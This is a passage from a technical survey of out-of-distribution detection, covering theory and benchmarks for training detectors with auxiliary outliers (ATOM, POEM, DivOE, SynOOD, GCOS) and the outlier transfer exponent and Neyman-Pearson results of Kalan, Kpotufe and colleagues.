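Now add auxiliary outliers on a sphere of radius $\sigma_o\sqrt d$ around $\mu$, where $\sigma_o$ is larger than $\sigma$ by at most a constant factor. Their density is at least $\eta$ times that of a uniform distribution on the sphere, for some $\eta>0$, so no part of the border is empty. If also $\sigma^2\gamma^2\ge C\epsilon\sigma_o d$, the guarantees hold with

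$$n\ge\frac{Cd}{\gamma^4}\log\frac1\alpha\qquad\text{and}\qquad m\ge\frac{e^{C\gamma^4}}{\eta}\log\frac{d\sigma}{\alpha}.$$

The learner first averages the smaller ID sample, which puts its estimate within about $\sigma\gamma^2$ of $\mu$. It then searches that neighbourhood for a centre where a ball slightly smaller than the sphere contains as few auxiliary outliers as possible. A ball centred at $\mu$ contains none, but one centred more than $\sigma\gamma/4$ away contains part of the sphere, and a large enough sample has outliers there. In high dimensions, however, most of the sphere lies nearly at right angles to the ball's shift from $\mu$ and stays outside the ball. The part inside may be as small as $e^{-C\gamma^4}$ of the sphere, which is why $m$ grows so fast.

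Chen and colleagues use $\gamma=d^{1/8}$ as an example, which is about 2.7 for a CIFAR-sized input. With all constants and logarithms set to 1, auxiliary outliers then reduce the number of ID examples needed from about 470 to 55, but the learner needs $10^{24}/\eta$ outliers. If the outliers are exactly uniform on the sphere, their average gives the centre, and about 400 are enough. For pixel values with a standard deviation of 0.25, the same settings allow an attack to change each value by at most about 0.0006, a fiftieth of the usual 8/255.

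In this theorem, the guarantee that the detector catches unseen outliers comes from restricting the detectors to balls and keeping test outliers at a distance. Auxiliary outliers only reduce the number of ID examples needed, since a learner without any outliers gets the same miss rate from a larger ID sample. The auxiliary outliers may lie farther out than the nearest test outliers, because the ID data determine the radius.

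### Far outliers and outlier mining

Large image collections consist mostly of images that look nothing like the ID data. Chen and colleagues model this with an auxiliary set in which a small share $\nu$ lies on the sphere, another share $\nu$ is ID data included by accident, and the rest are obvious outliers drawn from a very wide Gaussian. The search for the centre then fails because the obvious outliers lie outside every candidate ball and so don't help distinguish good centres from bad ones. The stray ID data also count against the correct centre.

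Outlier mining means selecting the informative outliers before training on them. In the theorem, the learner keeps only auxiliary examples whose distance from the estimated centre is close to $\sigma_o\sqrt d$. This restores the guarantee if the sphere lies far enough outside the ID data and

$$m\ge\frac{e^{C\gamma^4}}{\nu^2\eta^2}\log\frac{d\sigma}{\alpha}.$$

If only 1% of the auxiliary set lies on the sphere, the factor $1/\nu^2$ is 10,000.

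The practical method, also called ATOM, trains a neural network with an extra class for outliers. Before each pass through the training data, it scores 400,000 random auxiliary images and ranks them from most to least ID-like. It skips the top share $q$ and trains on the next 100,000. It also applies adversarial training to half of each batch, changing the outliers slightly to make them harder for the network to flag.

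This selection uses the network's score, whereas the mining in the theorem uses distance. An image far from the ID data still ranks high if the network nearly classifies it as ID. Mining by score can therefore correct mistakes far from the border, provided that the auxiliary collection has images there.

Skipping the top of the ranking protects against near-duplicates of ID images. On CIFAR-100, with 80 Million Tiny Images as the auxiliary set, FPR95 was 44.38% with no skipping, 26.91% at $q=0.125$ and 38.56% at $q=0.75$. With a downsampled ImageNet, which has fewer near-duplicates, no skipping worked best. Switching to this auxiliary set lowered the main CIFAR-100 result from 32.30% to 15.49%, so the source of the outliers mattered at least as much as how they were selected.

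### Small changes to the outliers

Chen and colleagues also tested detectors on altered outliers. The table shows their 2020 CIFAR-10 results as FPR95 averaged over six test sets, with one training run per method. For corruptions, they took 75 versions of each image, with changes such as blur, noise and simulated weather, and used the most ID-like one. For small pixel changes, they used the network's gradients to find the most harmful alteration of at most 8/255 per value.

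| Training | Unaltered | Corruptions | Small pixel changes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 3.66% | 56.25% | 99.94% | 99.99% |
| Mining only | 1.87% | 30.58% | 99.90% | 99.99% |
| Adversarial training only | 2.65% | 42.28% | 44.31% | 65.17% |
| ATOM (both) | 1.69% | 25.26% | 20.55% | 38.89% |

The jump from 3.66% to 99.94% is hard to reconcile with a detector that flags everything beyond the border. A change of 8/255 is far too small to turn a house number into a truck, yet almost every outlier had an accepted input within that distance. The accepted region must therefore extend far beyond the ID data, in pockets where ordinary photographs rarely fall. Mining alone left the figure at 99.90%, so choosing outliers nearer the border did not eliminate those pockets.

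ATOM closed many of the gaps on CIFAR-10 but still missed a fifth of the attacked outliers. On CIFAR-100, its miss rate rose only from 32.30% to 38.72% under small pixel changes, but reached 93.15% under corruptions, which its training did not include.

### Networks that accept inputs beyond the border

The second premise can fail even in one dimension. Suppose ID data lie between −1 and 1, and auxiliary outliers fill the intervals from −2.5 to −1.5 and from 1.5 to 2.5. Most image networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which compute $(t)_+=\max(t,0)$. Four of them are enough for

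$$g(x)=(x-1)_+ +(-x-1)_+ -2(x-2)_+ -2(-x-2)_+ .$$

Let the detector flag $x$ when $g(x)\ge0.5$. The function is 0 on ID data, rises to 1 at $x=\pm2$ and then decreases without bound, so the detector flags exactly the two intervals with auxiliary outliers and accepts everything beyond them. Without the last two units, it would flag every $x$ with $|x|\ge1.5$. Both detectors fit the training data perfectly, and the auxiliary outliers cover the border on both sides, but only the detector without those units flags the test outliers beyond 2.5.

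Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, show that acceptance far out is normal for ReLU classifiers whose confidence serves as the score. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions, and within each region its raw class outputs are linear functions plus constants. Start at the origin and move in a direction $x$. After some distance the path stays in one region forever, because there are finitely many and a straight line can't re-enter a convex region it has left. From then on, the output for class $k$ at $\alpha x$ is $\alpha\langle v_k,x\rangle+a_k$, and the probability of the class $k^*$ with the steepest slope is

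$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_{k\ne k^*}e^{\alpha\langle v_k-v_{k^*},x\rangle+a_k-a_{k^*}}}\;\longrightarrow\;1\qquad(\alpha\to\infty).$$

This holds for almost every direction, as long as no two classes have identical slopes in a region. Training on auxiliary outliers near the ID data does not make the slopes equal far away. Hein and colleagues contrast this with radial basis function networks, whose outputs are weighted sums of bell-shaped functions centered around the training points. Far from all training points, these functions approach zero, so the probabilities approach an even spread across the classes.

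Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues multiplied noise images by increasing factors until a CIFAR-10 network reached 99.9% confidence, which took a median factor of 8.1. After they clipped the results back to valid pixel values, the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of them. Training on worst-case changes to noise images raised the median factor to 45.3 and reduced the share of clipped images with confidence above 95% to 3.4%. On house-number classifiers, that share was still 50.2% after the same training.

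Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) tested the second premise in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection*. Their ID data formed two round clusters in the plane, at (−10, 0) and (10, 0), with auxiliary outliers close around them. Test outliers filled a box from −50 to 50 in both directions. A classifier trained to be unconfident on the auxiliary outliers was still highly confident on many test outliers far from the clusters. The problem disappeared when the auxiliary outliers were spread over the whole box.

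A classifier with a separate outlier class also worked with border outliers alone, probably because high confidence far from the data does no harm if the outlier class's output rises fastest there. Vernekar and colleagues say they cannot guarantee this, and the four-unit network above is a counterexample, since its outlier output falls beyond the border. The first premise was also hard to satisfy, because the generative network they trained to produce border outliers covered only part of the border, even in two dimensions. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019) follows up by generating two categories of outliers, which are meant to cover the whole border.

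Another option is to design the model so that its confidence is low far from the training data. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019) guarantees this by combining a classifier with density estimates for ID data and outliers. The guarantee does not extend to all real photographs. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the method missed 3.39% of unaltered outliers on CIFAR-10 and 99.91% after small pixel changes.

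### Selecting and building border outliers

Later methods try to supply better border outliers, either by selecting them from a collection or by generating them.

*POEM* (Ming, Fan and Li, 2022) selects 50,000 outliers from a pool of 400,000, and so assumes that the pool already contains outliers near every part of the border. Always choosing the outliers closest to the current boundary could keep repeating that boundary's mistakes, so POEM maintains a probability distribution over linear boundaries in feature space, draws one before each pass, and selects the outliers closest to it.

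Their theorem assumes ID data from $N(\mu,\sigma^2I)$, auxiliary outliers from $N(-\mu,\sigma^2I)$ and a flat boundary. It has no separate distribution for test outliers, so it says nothing about transfer to unseen kinds. Even within this model, it compares only bounds. Let $\epsilon$ now be the average distance of the selected outliers from the true boundary, measured in log-odds. With $\sigma=1$, $\lVert\mu\rVert=10$ and unlimited data, the bound on the error rate is

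$$1-\Phi\Big(3.42-\frac{\epsilon}{40}\Big).$$

Unselected outliers have an average distance of 200, which gives a bound of 94%, while outliers exactly on the boundary give a bound of 0.03%. But the detector trained on unselected outliers already has an error rate of about $10^{-23}$, so selection improves the bound without usefully improving the detector.

On CIFAR-10, POEM had an FPR95 of 2.54%, compared with 4.38% for greedy mining and 4.62% for random selection with POEM's training loss. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 15.14%, 19.96% and 19.25%, respectively. Selecting outliers only by their closeness to the current boundary, as greedy mining does, therefore helped little, and on CIFAR-100 it did slightly worse than random selection.

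The benefit also depends on the setup. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned trained classifiers with Tiny ImageNet as the auxiliary set, POEM had an FPR95 of 17.81% on CIFAR-10, compared with 18.15% for random selection with the same kind of loss and 13.76% for plain outlier exposure.

DivOE assumes that the collected outliers do not reach the border but that limited pixel changes can move them towards it without turning them into ID data. It changes some of the outliers in each batch to maximise the outlier loss, much as ATOM's adversarial training does. Its supporting theorem adapts the one from POEM and has the same limits. DivOE lowered FPR95 from 13.76% to 11.66% on CIFAR-10 and from 27.67% to 24.80% on CIFAR-100. Extrapolating every outlier in the batch could make detection worse than leaving some unchanged, which suggests that training still needed the original outliers farther from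 the ID data.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, turn in-distribution photographs into images near the border. A language model lists things in the background, such as the bamboo around a panda, and an image generator gradually replaces the panda with them, guided by a standard classifier's outlier score. Their method, SynOOD, uses the resulting images to fine-tune a detector based on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It assumes that the classifier's border is also the relevant border for CLIP, and that replacing objects with their surroundings covers enough of it. Li and colleagues offer no theorem for either assumption.

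With ImageNet-1K as ID data, SynOOD reduced average FPR95 to 14.27%, from 25.40% for the same kind of detector without the synthetic images. Most of the gain came from two of the four test sets. FPR95 fell from 35.59% to 12.12% on Places but barely changed on SUN (20.53% to 20.46%), although both contain scenes. In a separate benchmark, the border images helped more on far outliers (25.73% to 17.11%) than on near ones (74.74% to 71.68%), the reverse of what outlier exposure did on ImageNet-200. This fits the idea that the effect of border outliers spreads outwards. It also shows that images made to lie near the border may not resemble the near outliers in a test.

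In *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (GCOS), Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026) generate features instead of images. GCOS starts at a class's mean feature vector and moves in the directions in which ID features vary least. It stops where an outlier score based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures deviations relative to the spread in each direction, lies between the 95th and 99th percentiles of the scores for held-out ID data. Karzanov and Detyniecki assume that outliers deviate from the ID data along these low-variance directions.

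Such a point can have the same score as ID data and still look very different from them. With 100 independent, normally distributed features, a point on this shell that deviates in only one direction must be 11.2 to 11.7 standard deviations from the mean, whereas ID examples get similar scores from many small deviations. GCOS also leaves most of the shell empty because it uses only selected directions, so it does not meet the condition $\eta>0$ in the ATOM theorem.

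GCOS takes its percentiles from conformal prediction, a statistical method that can guarantee a false-alarm rate when calibration and new ID data are exchangeable. Karzanov and Detyniecki do not claim that this guarantee holds during training, and it would not limit how many outliers go undetected. On photographs of unseen dog breeds, GCOS had an FPR95 of 0%, compared with 80% for the same network without synthetic outliers. On defective industrial objects, it had an FPR95 of 23.08%, compared with 3.08% for a competing method that generates outlier images with a diffusion model. On retinal photographs of unseen eye diseases, GCOS reduced FPR95 only from 81.5% to 73%.

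## Coverage of the decision boundary and the outlier transfer exponent

Auxiliary outliers near the ID data help a learner find where the accepted region should end. Auxiliary outliers elsewhere can do the same, even if they look nothing like the test outliers, provided that the best detector against the auxiliary outliers is also the best against the test outliers. The theory of outlier transfer builds on this idea. It concerns how much performance a detector loses when the two best detectors differ, and how many auxiliary outliers a learner needs to find the best detector when they are the same.

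### The fewest misses at a given false-alarm rate

In Neyman-Pearson classification, the best detector against the test outliers solves

$$\min_{h}\;M_O(h)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{FA}(h)\le\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the highest false-alarm rate that the developer will tolerate. If every possible detector is allowed, the Neyman-Pearson lemma gives the solution $h^*_O$. It flags an input when the likelihood ratio of outliers to ID data is high enough,

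$$\frac{p_O(x)}{p_I(x)}\ge\lambda,$$

with $\lambda$ set so that the false-alarm rate is exactly $\alpha$. To see why, take any rival $h$ that respects the limit. Where only $h^*_O$ flags, $p_O$ is at least $\lambda p_I$, and where only $h$ flags, it is less than $\lambda p_I$. Adding up the differences gives

$$M_O(h)-M_O(h^*_O)\;\ge\;\lambda\,\big[\alpha-\mathrm{FA}(h)\big]\;\ge\;0 .$$

In the running example, outliers with mean $\mu$ have a likelihood ratio of $e^{\mu x-\mu^2/2}$, which rises with $x$ for every positive $\mu$. Flagging $x>1.645$ is therefore best for both groups of outliers at $\alpha=5\%$, and no detector at this $\alpha$ can miss fewer than 19.6% of the test outliers, although the discrepancy is 0.55. Only the cut-off $\lambda$ differs, at 0.24 for the auxiliary outliers and 2.7 for the test outliers.

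The bounds in the earlier sections limit total misses, including those that no detector could avoid. Outlier transfer theory instead limits excess misses,

$$\mathcal E_O(h)=\max\{0,\;M_O(h)-M_O(h^*_O)\},$$

which are zero here. This is a weaker promise. If the test outliers followed $N(0.5,1)$, the same detector would still be the best and its excess would still be zero, but it would miss 87% of them. To turn a bound on excess misses into a bound on total misses, a developer also has to know how well the best detector does, and that depends on the test outliers.

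### When two groups of outliers share a best detector

*A Generalized Neyman-Pearson Criterion for Optimal Domain Adaptation* (Scott, 2018) gives a condition under which the source and target have the same best rule. The probability that an input is an outlier in the training mixture must be a strictly increasing function of the same probability in the deployed mixture. Both mixtures then rank inputs in the same order, from least to most likely to be an outlier. When the ID distribution doesn't change, the condition is that $p_A/p_I$ increases strictly with $p_O/p_I$. The running example meets it, since $p_A/p_I = e^{-3}(p_O/p_I)^{1.6}$.

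Once the ranking is known, only the cut-off remains to be set, and ID data are enough to set it for a limit on false alarms. Scott mainly studies a limit on the share of all deployed inputs that the detector flags, which suits a team that can follow up only a fixed share of inputs. Unlabelled deployment data are enough to set the cut-off for this limit. If 1% of deployed inputs are outliers from $N(2.5,1)$ and the team can inspect 5% of all inputs, the cut-off is 1.72 and the detector misses 22% of the outliers.

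Scott requires the training support to contain the deployed support but allows the density ratio to be unbounded. This is compatible with Ben-David and Urner's hardness result, which holds even for bounded ratios, because Ben-David and Urner ask for a small total error from a limited sample, whereas Scott shows that the excess error vanishes as the samples grow.

Proposition 3.6 of Kalan and Kpotufe relaxes the condition further. For a given $\alpha$, the whole ranking doesn't have to match, only the region that the best detector flags. Suppose a detector can tell only whether a photograph is blurred, dark or clear:

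| | Blurred | Dark | Clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID data | 2.5% | 2.5% | 95% |
| Auxiliary outliers | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Test outliers | 60% | 30% | 10% |

When the false-alarm limit $\alpha$ is 5%, the same detector is best for both the auxiliary and the test outliers. It flags blurred and dark photographs and misses 10% of each group. When $\alpha$ is 2.5%, a detector can flag only one of the two kinds. The best detector for the auxiliary outliers then flags dark photographs and misses 70% of the test outliers, while one that flags blurred photographs would miss only 40%. So whether the auxiliary outliers lead to the right detector can depend on the false-alarm limit.

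The proposition also applies to outliers outside the ID support, but only if the detector flags everything there by default. An example by Kalan and Kpotufe shows why. ID data lie between −2 and 2, with a density that falls linearly from its peak at 0 to zero at both ends. Auxiliary outliers are uniform between 1 and 2, and test outliers are uniform between 4/3 and 8/3. One detector flags everything from 1.5 upwards, and another flags only points between 1.5 and 2. Both flag 1/32 of the ID data (the paper incorrectly gives 1/16) and miss half of the auxiliary outliers, which is the best possible at that false-alarm rate. But the first misses 12.5% of the test outliers, while the second misses 62.5%.

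Flagging by default is hard to arrange in practice, because a finite sample doesn't reveal exactly where the ID support ends.

### The outlier transfer exponent

If the same detector is best for both auxiliary and test outliers, a learner can approach it with enough auxiliary outliers. The number required depends on how often auxiliary outliers fall between the best detector's boundary and the boundaries of detectors that perform nearly as well.

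Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, introduced the transfer exponent to measure this in ordinary classification, and Kalan and Kpotufe adapted it to outliers. Let $h^*_A$ be the detector in the class $H$ that misses the fewest auxiliary outliers at false-alarm level $\alpha$. If several tie, take the one that misses the most test outliers. Write $[u]_+$ for $\max\{0,u\}$. A number $\rho>0$ is an outlier transfer exponent if, for some constant $C$ and some slack $r>0$,

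$$\big[M_O(h)-M_O(h^*_A)\big]_+^{\,\rho}\;\le\;C\,\big[M_A(h)-M_A(h^*_A)\big]_+$$

for every $h$ in $H$ with $\mathrm{FA}(h)\le\alpha+r$. With $C=1$ and $\rho=2$, for example, a detector within one percentage point of the best auxiliary miss rate can lose up to 10 points on test outliers.

Kalan and Kpotufe show that any $\rho\ge1$ can occur even when the same detector is best for both auxiliary and test outliers. In their example, ID data follow $N(-1,1)$, test outliers are uniform between 0 and 1, and auxiliary outliers have density $\rho x^{\rho-1}$ on the same interval. The detectors flag everything from $t$ to 1, and $\alpha$ is the share of ID data between 0 and 1, or 13.6%. The best detector has $t=0$ and misses no outliers of either kind. A detector with $t>0$ misses a fraction $t$ of test outliers and $t^\rho$ of auxiliary outliers, so the exponent is $\rho$ with $C=1$.

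At $t=0.1$ the detector misses 10% of test outliers. It also misses 10% of auxiliary outliers if $\rho=1$, but only 1% if $\rho=2$ and 0.01% if $\rho=4$. A learner that only minimises misses on its sample may choose any $t$ up to the smallest auxiliary outlier. Among 100,000 auxiliary outliers, the smallest is typically around 0.00001 for $\rho=1$, 0.003 for $\rho=2$ and 0.06 for $\rho=4$. If the learner sets $t$ to that value, the detector misses the same share of test outliers.

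The exponent can also be below 1, which Hanneke and Kpotufe call super-transfer. With $\rho=1/2$, 32% of auxiliary outliers lie below 0.1, compared with 10% of test outliers, so a learner locates the boundary faster from auxiliary outliers than it would from test outliers. This is a reason to collect auxiliary outliers near the boundary, provided that boundary is also the right one for test outliers.

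The exponent can be 1 even when the supports are disjoint. In another of their examples, source and target data lie evenly on two spheres of different sizes around the same centre, and every classifier is a flat boundary through that centre. Each boundary makes equally many errors on both spheres, so $\rho=1$ and $C=1$, although the density ratio is infinite. (Conversely, if $h^*_A$ misses no auxiliary outliers, a density ratio of at most $C$ gives $\rho=1$ with the same constant.)

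Discrepancies can also be too pessimistic because they include classifiers that training would rule out. In an example from Hanneke and Kpotufe, the source is uniform between 0 and 2, the target is uniform between 0 and 1, and the correct threshold is 1/2. Every threshold's target error is at most twice its source error, so the target error falls to zero along with the source error. But the discrepancy stays at 1/4 because it includes thresholds far from 1/2.

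The definition includes the slack $r$ because a learner can only estimate false-alarm rates. Kalan and Kpotufe point out that the exponent may be small for a small slack and infinite for a larger one. Suppose blurred photographs make up 5% of ID data, 45% of auxiliary outliers and 80% of test outliers, while dark ones make up 5.5%, 50% and 10%. If a detector may flag only one kind, at $\alpha=5\%$ it has to flag the blurred ones, and it misses 20% of test outliers. With half a percentage point of slack, it may flag the dark ones instead, which catches more auxiliary outliers but misses 90% of test outliers, so no finite exponent covers this case.

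### The best achievable rate

Let $m$ be the number of auxiliary outliers, $m_O$ the number of labelled test outliers available for training (often zero), and $d$ the VC dimension of the class. Kalan and Kpotufe show that the lowest excess miss rate any learner can guarantee is of order

$$\min\Big\{\;\Delta+\Big(\frac{d}{m}\Big)^{\frac1{2\rho}},\;\;\Big(\frac{d}{m_O}\Big)^{\frac12}\Big\},\qquad \Delta=M_O(h^*_A)-M_O(h^*_O).$$

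Here both best detectors belong to the class. For any learner, the excess is at least a constant times this amount for some distributions with the given $\rho$ and $\Delta$. Kalan and Kpotufe also describe a procedure that achieves this lower bound up to constant and logarithmic factors.

$\Delta$ is the loss from using the best auxiliary detector, and more auxiliary outliers do not reduce it. In the photograph table, $\Delta$ is zero at $\alpha=5\%$ and 30 percentage points at $\alpha=2.5\%$. It can be small even when the best detectors for auxiliary and test outliers differ. If the test outliers in the running example had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the best detector would also flag $x$ below about −3.3, but the loss from ignoring this region would be only 0.1 points. If the test outliers came from $N(-4,1)$, $\Delta$ would be 99 points.

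The other part of the auxiliary term shrinks as $m$ grows, but slowly when $\rho$ is large. The table leaves out constants and uses $d=10$ and $m=100{,}000$.

| $\rho$ | Auxiliary rate term | Growth in $m$ needed to halve it | Labelled test outliers with the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 4 times | 100,000 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 16 times | 1,000 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 256 times | 100 |

At $\rho=4$, 100 labelled test outliers are therefore worth as much as 100,000 auxiliary ones, even if $\Delta$ is zero.

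The factor of 2 in the exponent comes from statistical noise. In the simplest case of the proof, outliers take one of two values, each of which makes up a share $\alpha$ of the ID data, so a detector can flag only one. The more common value accounts for 55% of test outliers but, for $\rho=2$, only 50.5% of auxiliary ones. Flagging the wrong value lowers the detection rate on test outliers by 10 percentage points. Identifying the more common value takes on the order of 100 test outliers, but on the order of 10,000 auxiliary ones.

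The lower bound requires a VC dimension of at least 3. One-sided thresholds, which have dimension 1, are easier because the best one is the lowest that the false-alarm limit allows, and a learner can find it from ID data alone. Kalan and Kpotufe (2024), in *Distribution-Free Rates in Neyman-Pearson Classification*, found a similar split without any shift between training and test outliers. The worst-case excess shrinks only as one over the square root of the sample size for classes that meet a certain condition, but other classes allow faster learning.

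For networks, the upper bound is hard to use because $d$ is large. Even a linear detector on 512 fixed features has $d=513$. With $m=100{,}000$ auxiliary outliers, the rate term is 0.07 for $\rho=1$, 0.27 for $\rho=2$ and 0.52 for $\rho=4$. Training all the weights of a network can raise $d$ above $m$, which makes the term exceed 1.

The guarantee on false alarms is also loose at realistic sample sizes. With $d=10$, 100,000 ID examples and 95% confidence, the theorem allows the false-alarm rate to exceed $\alpha$ by up to 39 percentage points. Held-out ID data would give a much tighter estimate for the finished detector, but the theorem still requires a finite exponent for every detector whose false-alarm rate is within that margin.

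More fundamentally, a developer can't estimate $\rho$ or $\Delta$ from ID data and auxiliary outliers, because both also depend on the test outliers. With auxiliary outliers from $N(4,1)$, $\Delta$ could be zero or 99 points. If the auxiliary density is $2x$ between 0 and 1, the exponent is 2 for uniform test outliers and 1 for test outliers with the same density. In standard outlier exposure $m_O$ is zero, so the second term of the minimum doesn't help and the guarantee depends entirely on assumptions about $\rho$ and $\Delta$.

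### Choosing with a few labelled test outliers

A small number of labelled test outliers can limit the damage, even if the developer doesn't know $\rho$ or $\Delta$. Kalan and Kpotufe train one detector on auxiliary outliers, $\hat h_A$, and one on the labelled test outliers, $\hat h_O$, under the same false-alarm limit. They keep $\hat h_A$ if its miss rate on the test outliers satisfies

$$\widehat M_O(\hat h_A)\;\le\;\widehat M_O(\hat h_O)+c\sqrt{A},\qquad A=\frac{d}{m_O}\ln\frac{m_O}{d}+\frac{1}{m_O}\ln\frac1\delta,$$

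where $c$ is a constant and $m_O$ is at least $d$. Otherwise they use $\hat h_O$.

If $\hat h_A$ is the better detector, it passes this check with high probability. If it passes despite being worse, the extra misses are of order $\sqrt A$, which is about the error from training on test outliers alone. So the excess matches the smaller of the two terms in the rate, up to constants and logarithms.

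Picking the detector with the lower observed miss rate works less well. Hanneke and Kpotufe note that this kind of validation adds an error of order $1/\sqrt{m_O}$, which can be much larger than the error of a detector trained on plentiful auxiliary data. But the tolerance can be so large that the check rejects only very poor auxiliary detectors. With $d=10$, $\delta=5\%$ and $c=1$, the tolerance is 62 percentage points for 50 test outliers and still 22 points for 1,000.

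Unlabelled deployment data can help when the best source classifier is also the best target classifier. Hanneke and Kpotufe measure how much the classifiers that fit the source data nearly as well as the best one disagree on unlabelled target data. If they hardly disagree, more source data won't help much and training can stop. In the running example, one-sided thresholds would pass this check even for outliers from $N(-4,1)$, because every well-fitting threshold accepts nearly all of them. The excess over the best one-sided threshold is zero, even though all these thresholds miss almost every outlier.

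A detector trained on both sets of outliers sometimes beats the better of the two detectors trained on one set alone. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2024), in *Help Me Help You*, study when this happens in classification and regression without a false-alarm limit. Auxiliary data alone can't rule out detectors that rely on a feature the test outliers lack, such as traces of resizing. A few test outliers can rule out those detectors, and the many auxiliary outliers can then be used to set a precise threshold on a feature both sets share.

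Hanneke and Kpotufe capture this with a function they call the strong modulus of transfer. It gives the largest excess risk on the target among predictors that do nearly as well as possible on both datasets. Their earlier exponent depends only on how predictors do on the source, so it can't reflect the benefit of combining the data. They show that combining never improves on the rate from the better dataset alone when the loss and the hypothesis class are both convex. They concede that the strong modulus is unknown in advance and impractical to estimate, but their learning procedure achieves nearly the best rate without it.

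### A trainable algorithm

Kalan and Kpotufe's procedure counts mistakes, which makes exact training intractable for most hypothesis classes. *Transfer Neyman-Pearson Algorithm for Outlier Detection* (Kalan, Neugut and Kpotufe, 2025) replaces the counts with a surrogate loss, a continuous function that is at least 1 whenever the detector is wrong. Keeping the average loss on ID data below $\alpha$ therefore keeps the false-alarm rate below $\alpha$.

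The procedure minimises the loss on auxiliary outliers under two constraints. The loss on ID data may exceed $\alpha$ only slightly, and the loss on labelled test outliers must be close to the lowest that training on those outliers alone achieves. The upper bound on the excess loss again has two terms. One contains $\Delta$ and $(1/\sqrt m)^{1/\rho}$, and the other shrinks as $1/\sqrt{m_O}$. The theorem assumes bounded Rademacher complexity, which suits networks with bounded weights better than finite VC dimension does. But the constants are so large that, with 50 test outliers and $\delta=5\%$, the second term is more than three times the largest possible loss, even for a class of zero complexity.

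The practical version, TLNP, trains several networks on a weighted sum of the three losses. It tries a range of weights for the auxiliary outliers and, for each, adjusts the weight of the ID data until the false-alarm rate is close to $\alpha$. It then keeps the networks whose miss rate on the labelled test outliers is within $0.5/\sqrt{m_O}$ of the lowest (7 percentage points for 50 outliers). It selects the one of these that misses the fewest auxiliary outliers.

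Kalan and colleagues tested TLNP on tables of numerical features rather than images. Two tasks used climate simulations with 124 features, where the outliers were hours or days of heavy rain. The test outliers came from one group of locations and the auxiliary outliers from neighbouring groups. A third task used NASA weather data from two distant locations, in the US and Africa. In the financial task, the outliers were people who fell seriously behind on a loan. People aged 36 or under were the test data, and older people were the auxiliary data. The synthetic task drew auxiliary and test outliers from the same normal distribution. The table shows miss rates with 50 labelled test outliers and 2,500 auxiliary ones. The false-alarm limit was 10% for the financial data and 5% elsewhere.

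| Task | Test outliers only | Auxiliary outliers only | Both, pooled | Better of the two detectors | TLNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate, first target | 29% | 40% | 39% | 30% | 26% |
| Climate, second target | 26% | 22% | 22% | 23% | 18% |
| NASA weather | 40% | 70% | 72% | 40% | 37% |
| Financial | 83% | 83% | 84% | 82% | 57% |
| Synthetic | 60% | 42% | 42% | 60% | 45% |

On the NASA data, the auxiliary outliers were misleading, and TLNP avoided the harm. TLNP's small advantages on this data and on the first climate target were within the variation between runs. On the second climate target, it clearly beat both single-source detectors. In the climate tasks, adding more auxiliary outliers soon stopped helping, which Kalan and colleagues attribute to a large $\Delta$.

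If each of the 15 features in the synthetic task has a mean of 0.5 among outliers and 0 among ID data, the best possible detector has a miss rate of 38.5%. Miss rates are then higher than this by about 3.5 percentage points with auxiliary outliers alone, 6.5 with TLNP and 21.5 with test outliers alone. The "better of the two" method, modelled on Kalan and Kpotufe's rule, did no better than the detector trained on 50 test outliers, although it could have selected the one trained on 2,500 equally relevant auxiliary outliers. A tolerance should prevent this failure, but the method's description doesn't mention one.

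On the financial data, neither group of outliers alone did much better than flagging 10% of inputs at random, which would miss 90% of outliers, but TLNP missed only 57%. The bound permits such a gain but doesn't predict it, because it takes the smaller of two terms, each of which depends on only one group. *Help Me Help You* may explain the gain, since it describes how a few test outliers can rule out misleading detectors while auxiliary outliers refine the rest. The result that rules out such gains applies only to convex classes, and networks don't form one.

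### When the ID data change as well

These results assume that the ID distribution is the same in training and deployment. If the ID data in the running example moved from $N(0,1)$ to $N(0.5,1)$, the false-alarm rate at the threshold 1.645 would rise from 5% to 12.6%. *Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift* (Kalan, Neugut and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to this case when developers have a small labelled sample of both ID data and outliers from deployment.

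Their procedure first keeps the detectors that do well on the small deployment sample. Some of these appear to meet the false-alarm limit only because the sample is small. To remove them, the procedure finds the lowest limit at or above $\alpha$ that at least one remaining detector meets on the old ID data, and discards detectors that exceed it. Auxiliary outliers then help choose among the rest. The bound replaces the exponent with a transfer modulus, the largest error on deployment data among detectors whose error on the old data is below a given level. The earlier bounds follow as a special case when the ID distribution stays the same.

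Kalan and colleagues tested the method on heavy-rain data with $\alpha=10\%$, using 40 deployment examples of each class and between 50 and 950 older ones. Compared with training on deployment data alone, the method kept false alarms closer to the limit and missed fewer outliers when the older data were informative, and it did about as well when they were uninformative. The theorem doesn't cover samples this small, because at $\alpha=10\%$ and 95% confidence it requires more than 21,000 ID examples from deployment.

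## Measuring transfer to unseen outliers

A sample of test outliers makes some of the unknown quantities in the bounds measurable. For example, a classifier that separates auxiliary from test outliers with accuracy $a$ shows that the discrepancy is at least $2a-1$. But this is a limit from below, and a bound on misses needs a limit from above. A developer who has test outliers can also simply run the detector on them. If it misses 20 out of 100, its miss rate on outliers of that kind is between 13% and 29% with 95% confidence, and no theory of transfer is necessary. (The same outliers could also help to train or choose the detector, as in the previous section.)

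Deployment usually provides less than that: a stream of unlabelled inputs, most of them ID data.

### The share of flagged inputs

Let $\pi$ be the share of outliers among deployed inputs, and $q$ the share of all deployed inputs that the detector flags. Flagged inputs are either false alarms or caught outliers, so

$$q=(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FA}+\pi\,(1-M_O),\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad M_O=1-\frac{q-(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FA}}{\pi}.$$

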